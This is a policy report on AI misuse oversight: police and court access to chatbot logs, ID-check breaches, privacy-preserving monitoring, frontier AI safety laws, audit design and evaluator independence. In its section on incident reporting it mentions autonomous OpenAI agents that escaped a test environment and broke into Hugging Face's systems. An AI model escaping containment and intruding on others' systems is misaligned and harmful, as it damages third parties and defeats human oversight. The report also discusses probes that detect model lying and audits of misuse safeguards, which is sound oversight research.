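OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026. Its 2026 summary gives only the number of requests received, not how many led the company to disclose data.

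| Half-year | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to have a subpoena, court order or equivalent before it discloses non-content data, which includes a user's name, email address and payment details. US agencies can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge. OpenAI requires a search warrant or equivalent for content, meaning the prompts, answers and files themselves. A judge grants a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The police could therefore get Martin's name with a subpoena, but they would need a warrant to read his letters.

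Emergency requests to OpenAI for user data need no court order. The agency explains the danger, why it has no time for the usual legal process, and how the data would help. OpenAI then decides whether someone faces death or serious injury. It seems to have been strict in late 2025, when it disclosed data in only one case out of ten. OpenAI normally notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it, but may skip the notice in an emergency.

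The table leaves out national security requests, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The true number of requests could be three times the number of content requests.

The risk to an ordinary user is still tiny. OpenAI, which now has over a billion weekly users, disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts, and no government requests of any kind in the previous six months. But requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in a year and a half, and police are probably still learning what chatbots store. OpenAI also seems to approach the police more often than they come to it with a warrant, judging by its 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026. No judge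 reviews a referral before the company makes it.

### From safety log to court exhibit

Newspapers have obtained far more conversations than the police have. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even "supposedly temporary private chats" (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

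OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order forced it to break that promise for most consumers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order did not affect business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, universities on ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI had never stored and so could not preserve.

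The order ended by agreement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named.

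Separately, the publishers and OpenAI disagreed about which conversations the publishers could examine. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later tried to limit the sample to conversations that matched search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) explains that Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given their data to the company voluntarily.

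The sample excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, which says it is unclear how well OpenAI removed personal details. Removing them thoroughly is hard, because someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a divorce may be identifiable without a name. The publishers, by contrast, alleged that OpenAI's redactions had hidden outlets' names and made the logs hard to search, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

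None of these users had anything to do with the lawsuit, and OpenAI hadn't stored their conversations to help newspapers prove infringement. The same thing could happen to logs that a company keeps to catch hackers. Anthropic's rule that reviewers may open a conversation only for safety reasons doesn't bind a judge.

Courts can also make a named person's conversations public. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of the shooter's chats to be released on December 8. Corley held back only the parts about weapons and explosives. The public interest in disclosure is strong in this case because the chats will help outsiders judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

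Part of the ruling could affect everyone else. OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley didn't rule that the Act excludes chatbots, but if other courts do, the warrant requirement would rest on the Constitution and on OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change.

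Monitoring can also make people worry about who reads their conversations. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested the claim.

### Stolen identity documents

In autumn 2025, hackers broke into 5CA, a company that handled customer service for the chat platform Discord, and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. They had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age, mostly because they thought Discord's age check was wrong. Anthropic asks flagged users for ID for a similar purpose.

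Discord's breach is one of many. *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a list of incidents since 2011 in which someone leaked, stole or sold data collected for identity or age checks. In 41 of the 88, the exposed data included identity documents or biometric data such as selfies and fingerprints. Mysterium VPN, which compiled the list, sells privacy software and so benefits from alarm about leaks. The list includes Persona, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use, for exposing its website's configuration, a much less serious failure than losing passports.

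A larger theft came to light in September 2026, when Krebs (2026), a security journalist, found a criminal service selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, including Krebs's own. Nearly 400,000 more appeared within a day, which suggested that the thieves still had access. Krebs asked friends and relatives where they had shown their licences and traced several scans to car rental desks and one to a cannabis dispensary. The businesses pointed to IDScan.net, a company that checks IDs, and the FBI opened an investigation. According to Zyphe, which also sells identity checks, IDScan's notice lists names and ID numbers but not images, so the extent of the breach is still uncertain.

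These checks were done in person, so they are weak evidence of how often online checks leak. The leaks still matter for AI companies, because if Martin bought a scan of a stranger's licence, he might use it to pass an identity check. The provider's log would then link his fraud to an innocent person. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder, though a skilled forger may get past that too. Every business that collects IDs therefore risks making other businesses' identity checks less reliable.

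*One Million Passports Leaked Online* (Schneier, 2026) describes the mistake behind another breach involving cannabis dispensaries. The shops used passports, which are valuable documents, for a minor purpose on a system that protected them too weakly. Requiring a passport to use a chatbot creates the same mismatch, unless the task is dangerous enough to justify it. Deleting the data quickly reduces the damage from a breach. Fortune (2026) reports that when Discord tested Persona, the data could stay on file for at most seven days.

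### Questions people stop asking

The best evidence of self-censorship comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. The subjects came from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views of these articles had been rising, but after the news they dropped suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the calculation, and then kept falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same drop, which makes it less likely that people were simply reading Wikipedia less.

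The study is well designed but not conclusive. Penney had data on page views, not individual readers, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The study also concerns government spying, which may frighten people more than a company's fraud filter does. But a chatbot conversation reveals much more than a visit to an encyclopedia page. Someone who asks a chatbot about debts or an abortion may explain their whole situation, whereas a reader who looks up "car bomb" leaves only one ambiguous record.

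OpenAI could test this itself by checking whether, after news of the preservation order broke in June 2025, questions about health, law and politics became less common among consumers but not among the business customers whom the order exempted. Growth in total use wouldn't rule out such a decline, because someone who stops asking about depression may still ask for recipes every day.

### Who loses access

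An identity check excludes anyone without an accepted document. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in 2021. Many of them also have no internet connection, so the check itself would keep far fewer people from using a chatbot. Refugees, homeless people and teenagers in rich countries may also have trouble producing the right ID.

Some people have valid identity documents but are denied access because of their nationality. The order of June 2026 treated a foreign engineer in San Francisco the same as a foreign spy. Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and the company started with a "small group of trusted partners", according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Everyone else was excluded, whether or not they had misused anything. Such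 restrictions may be worthwhile for a few weeks of testing, but they give the chosen companies a head start over their competitors.

Tiered access is hardest on independent researchers, because an experienced penetration tester who works alone can't apply for the tiers that allow exploit development. Companies have a reason to admit only organisations to those tiers, since an employer can supervise its staff and has something to lose, but independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix. People who test an AI model's safeguards without permission also look much like attackers to a classifier, so monitoring may drive away some of the outsiders best placed to find the model's weaknesses.

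Wrongly banned users lose access too, and in early 2026 Anthropic had to reverse tens of thousands of bans. Stricter identity checks would make such mistakes more harmful. At present, a user who loses an account by mistake can often open another, even if the rules forbid it. If a provider tied every account to one person's ID, a mistaken ban would last until the provider admitted its error.

### Can a company monitor people and learn less about them?

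Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards any group with too few users, and has Claude describe each of the rest. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that several hundred accounts were writing to bookkeepers about changed bank details, but not who wrote any particular letter. Anthropic has also used Clio to detect misuse, including a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

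The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare threats. Clio might reveal a fraud network, but a lone user planning a shooting would probably fall into a group too small to show. To ban anyone, Anthropic has to trace the group back to individual accounts, so those users are no longer anonymous. Clio also leaves the original conversations in storage, so a court can still demand them.

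Other techniques reduce what a company learns at sign-up. Discord's software estimates a person's age from a face scan on their own device, and Discord receives only the age group, according to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. But if the software gets someone's age wrong, they need another way to prove it, which in 2025 meant sending a photo of an ID.

A digital credential can prove more about a user. For example, a government could check a person's passport once and put a signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot provider asks whether the user is over 18 or a US citizen, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that a valid credential supports the answer without revealing anything else in the credential. If such credentials had been widely used, Anthropic could have reopened Fable 5 to Americans in June 2026 without collecting passports.

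The credential can also make bans last. The phone combines a secret number with the provider's name to produce a code. The code is always the same for that person at that provider but different at every other provider. If OpenAI banned Martin's code, he couldn't come back with a new email address, but OpenAI wouldn't know his name and couldn't link him to his account at Anthropic.

That anonymity also means the police couldn't learn Martin's name from OpenAI. Designers can add a way for a court to unmask a user, but then someone has to hold the key, and that person can misuse it or lose it. Martin could also rent a credential from somebody who needs the money. Credentials mainly reduce the damage from breaches and don't widen access. A person without a passport still can't get a credential, and a foreigner covered by a nationality rule is still excluded.

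### What audits of developers cost users

Auditing a developer usually intrudes on users' privacy much less than monitoring does. Auditors can write their own prompts to test whether a model refuses to help with a poison, read the company's safety plans, and interview its staff. This exposes trade secrets and takes up employees' time, but it doesn't require access to anyone's conversations.

Auditors need real logs to assess how well a company monitors its users. How many they need depends on the kind of error they are looking for. In the earlier invented example, about 8% of the accounts the classifier flagged belonged to malicious users. A random sample of 400 flagged accounts would let auditors estimate that share to within about three percentage points. But the classifier also missed 1,000 malicious users among nearly 100 million unflagged accounts. Auditors would have to examine about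 100,000 of those accounts at random to expect to find one of them.

That would be a serious intrusion, and auditors have better ways to look for missed offenders. They could open test accounts, behave like Martin and see how long the company took to notice. This would invade no user's privacy, but it would test only the tricks the auditors think of. They could also have software pick out the most suspicious unflagged accounts and read only those. That would expose far fewer innocent people's conversations, but the auditors would miss any offender the software didn't pick out.

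The safeguards in the copyright case would also suit auditors. An auditor could accept stricter ones than the newspapers did, because the newspapers needed evidence they could use against OpenAI in court. An auditor could read a sample on the company's own computers and take away only counts and anonymised examples, leaving no second copy that could be stolen or sought by lawyers.

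## What must developers and deployers do, and how is it audited?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have placed safety duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. These duties cover a few catastrophic kinds of misuse, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and leave nearly all fraud to criminal law. Only Illinois requires an independent annual audit, starting in 2028.

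### Four laws for frontier developers

| Law | Developers covered | What they must do about misuse | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations in training | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
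| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State officials | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
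| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | An independent auditor every year, and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The three state laws rely on frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around this approach. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies in that case, and how it uses outsiders to assess them. The company chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards itself. It can also weaken them later, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

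The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, but the binding article doesn't list those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, gives the details. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must find another way to show that they comply. Signatories must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Weapons and cyberattacks are mainly misuse risks, and manipulation can be one when a propagandist uses the model. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering what users type and limiting API access to vetted users.

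Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. A first violation in Illinois or New York would cost it at most $1 million, less than half an hour of revenue. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but cut them before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Bad publicity probably worries a large company more than the current state fines.

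### Which clauses concern misuse?

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) then limits the definition to particular things the model might do.

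The clearest misuse clause covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another clause covers cyberattacks and crimes such as theft and extortion, but only where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This clause could apply when someone orders an AI agent to attack a power grid and then leaves the agent alone, but it seems not to apply when a hacker directs the model at every step, however much damage the attack does. The remaining clause covers models that evade human control, which is a failure of the system itself.

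Martin falls outside the definition because he supervises the model and steals far less than $1 billion. A developer could obey all three state laws and do nothing about him. The exclusion of smaller harms is deliberate and limits the paperwork to a few companies, but it also means that these laws are not an answer to AI fraud.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. For misuse, a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm on the catastrophic scale, so a developer that discovers and stops a plot to make a nerve agent doesn't have to report it under these laws. The definition has already excluded a serious accident in 2026, when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that California's law did not require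 a report.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law imposes similar duties yet. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but they differ in who would examine the developer.

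The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors might have little to measure a company against except its own plans. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a rule aimed more at accidents than at misuse.

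Supporters of private auditing think the government can't keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". That could work for frequent harms, because a verifier whose clients' models kept helping fraudsters would get a bad reputation. It works poorly for biological attacks, because years may pass without an attack, and in that time a careless verifier has the same record as a strict one and may charge less.

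If the federal government adopts an equivalent rule, Illinois will let developers follow it instead of the state's own, provided it also requires independent audits.

### An audit of misuse safeguards, step by step

Suppose a developer promises that its safeguards keep people without specialist training from getting help with biological weapons. An auditor first has to decide what the audit will cover. The same model may run in a chatbot, through an API and on a partner's cloud, and approved customers may have weaker filters. If the audit covers only the chatbot, attackers may find an easier route that nobody examined. The audit should also cover everything meant to stop the attacker: the model's refusals, the classifiers and the process for banning accounts.

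The auditor then needs a standard that can be tested, and "adequate safeguards" is too vague. A usable one might be that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting a working recipe. Somebody has to choose those numbers, and there is no agreed source for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet.

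Auditors need access to the model as users receive it and to a version with the safeguards turned off. Without the second version, they can't tell whether the safeguards are blocking a recipe or the model can't produce one. They also need records of past incidents, interviews with the staff who decided to release the model, and the company's own test results, including failed tests. Illinois entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. However, the company may forbid auditors to take notes or copies and may require them to read everything on its premises.

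The auditors attack the safeguards with their own prompts, in several languages and over long conversations. Suppose they make 600 attempts and none succeeds. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, the auditors would need around 11,700 attempts without a success. Software can generate that many attempts, but somebody who knows biology has to check the doubtful answers.

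If user monitoring led the provider to reliably ban the attacker after 20 attempts, the chance of success at the same 0.5% rate would fall to about 10%, at least until the attacker opened another account. Auditors may therefore underestimate how well the whole system prevents misuse if they test only the filter, or overestimate it if they trust the company's description of its bans.

The auditors must then judge how serious their findings are. A success that took an expert three weeks is less worrying than one that a teenager could copy from a website. In Illinois the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which leaves room for minor failures. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit method and name the people who did the work.

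Follow-up is the weakest part of the Illinois procedure. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, but the audit clause doesn't require it to fix problems by a set date or have the fixes tested. Prompt retesting matters for misuse safeguards because a filter that blocks one method may miss a slight variation. If the report shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Otherwise, the same problem may still be there at the next audit a year later.

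### Following a plan that may not work

An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework or whether its safeguards stop misuse, and the two checks can give different results. Suppose a framework requires a week of internal testing and a senior manager's signature before each release. A company with records of both would pass the first check, even if an outside tester could get past its filter in an afternoon. Another company with excellent filters might fail that check because it has no record of who approved them, even though it protects the public better.

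Illinois mainly requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own plan. The law doesn't say how strong safeguards must be, and the auditor examines compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. But if the framework makes a measurable promise, the auditor also has to check how well the safeguard works. For example, if the company writes that its classifier blocks 99% of a certain set of requests, an auditor can't confirm compliance without measuring the rate. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might also require auditors to test claims that a company makes elsewhere.

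This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since an auditor has more trouble finding a breach of a commitment to "appropriate measures" than of a commitment to "99%". A regulator could set a minimum test that every framework must include. The EU's code comes closer to this, because signatories generally have to let qualified outside evaluators test the model itself. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any.

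Evaluators are scarce enough to affect the timetable. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. Even with enough evaluators, audits may not change what companies do.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Developers resist giving outsiders deep access, partly because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access affects audit results, compared with data (in most of their tests, queries to the model) and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of each resource.

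They tried the probe on three tasks. In the first, it estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. In the second, it was used to detect a dishonest developer who answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it was used to test whether a large language model was lying. A probe with the deepest access could read the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer.

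The most useful resource depended on the task. For estimating fairness, more queries and a larger probe helped much more than access did, because the model's outputs already contained the information needed. Access was essential for detecting a dishonest developer. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, whatever their other resources.

Lie detection fell in between. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer and 100 example conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 examples. A probe with one hidden layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98.

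But when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with maximum data and access. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples.

None of these tasks tested safeguards against misuse, and the first two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers don't apply here, though the pattern may. Measuring how often a filter blocks a known set of dangerous requests resembles the fairness task, since both measure an average over outputs. An auditor could probably do it well from outside, given enough queries and an account that the company won't ban for sending them. Checking that the company hasn't given the auditor a specially cautious version of its model is more like catching the dishonest developer,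 and might require inside access.

Outside investigators have recently had little of any of these resources. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. Six days may be enough to reconstruct one incident from records, but without querying the model, the investigators couldn't test whether it would do the same again.

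### Who decides what the public reads?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

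The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also divide a small pool of experts and make it harder to compare the companies' safeguards.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, while it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want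 to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) still argues that some information must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

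The risk of helping malicious people is a strong reason to keep some details of misuse safeguard audits secret. If a report explained exactly how to get past a weapons filter, attackers could use those instructions until the company fixed the filter. This risk justifies temporarily withholding the method, but not hiding that the filter failed, how serious the failure was or how long the company took to respond. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can use that label to remove the most embarrassing findings.

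Illinois lets the company decide what to redact, which may include trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general, who enforces the law, also receives the redacted copy, and access on request under the law is subject to the same redactions. METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic may therefore be more open than the mandatory audit.

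A company can also end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and, in Accenture's case, pays them. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year.

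### What deployers must do

A deployer can often see misuse that the developer can't. Suppose Martin writes his letters in an invoicing program that a small software company built on a GPT model. The software company can see that he has never traded with the suppliers he names, and that all three hundred letters give the same new bank account. OpenAI sees only polite letters, mixed in with letters from the software company's other customers.

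The American frontier laws don't use this advantage. They apply to companies that train models, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* observes that New York's act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate group. Deployers' duties come mostly from their contracts with developers. A deployer that ignores misuse may lose access to the model, but no independent examiner checks whether it looks for misuse.

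The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. They wouldn't help with Martin anyway, because software for writing invoices isn't high-risk.

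The Act's list of banned practices deals with deliberate misuse more directly. A deployer may not use biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or political opinions, with a narrow exception for police. This would cover some of the ways a government might use AI to track a minority. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, and such a government would probably describe its programme that way.

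A deployer can also take on a developer's duties by modifying the model. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold is suitable for companies that make a model much more capable, but it misses the weakening of a model's refusals, which matters most for misuse and can be done with a tiny fraction of that computing.

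Audits of deployers already exist. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. A similar rule for misuse could require an auditor to check whether the invoicing company looks for customers like Martin and tells the developer when it finds one. The rule would have to exempt small firms or give them a very simple test, because thousands of companies build products on these models and most could not afford the kind of audit Illinois will require of OpenAI.

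## Do legal duties and audits change what companies do?

The laws on frontier AI developers are too new to show whether they prevent misuse, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. The best evidence on whether audits change behaviour comes from factories in India.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm couldn't keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for false reports. Yet factories, auditors and officials agreed that the results were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A factory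 could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost to take.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and assigned each one an auditor it couldn't replace. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

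Even a one-in-five chance of a back-check adds up over many readings. If the checks are independent, and an auditor invents ten readings, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

At the other factories, which remained under the old system, auditors reported that 93% met the legal limit for airborne dust, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported violations more often at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

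Pollution also fell at the factories in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower there than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

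Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.

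In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which was also the main weakness of the old Gujarat system. The state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. This might not be enough on its own, because the Gujarat trial changed several things at once, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the work. Paying auditors for accuracy also seems to have helped, since the pollution levels they reported jumped when the researchers began doing so in the second year.

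Back-checks would be harder to run on an AI company. Pollution has a unit and a legal limit, but nobody has agreed how often a filter may fail. The company may also change its filter between the two tests, so honest testers could get different results. A regulator could prevent this by having the company preserve the version the auditor tested. Finding enough qualified people to assign at random is a harder problem. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a market with a few well-known audit firms might reward honesty better, but they add that recent US history gives little reason to rely on this.

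Penalties may matter even more. The factories that cleaned up faced closure or the loss of their electricity, while the fines in Illinois and New York are small for a large developer. An accurate audit might still embarrass a company into improving, but the Gujarat trial didn't test that, because the reports went to the regulator and the factory.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring software, in force since July 2023, puts the duty on the employer, as the software's deployer. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. For software that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.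 The city sets no minimum, but employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents as job-seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer in October and November 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Some employers had no openings in New York at the time, but only 14 of the 267 that did had published an audit.

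A longer search found more audits, though still few. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published by early November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

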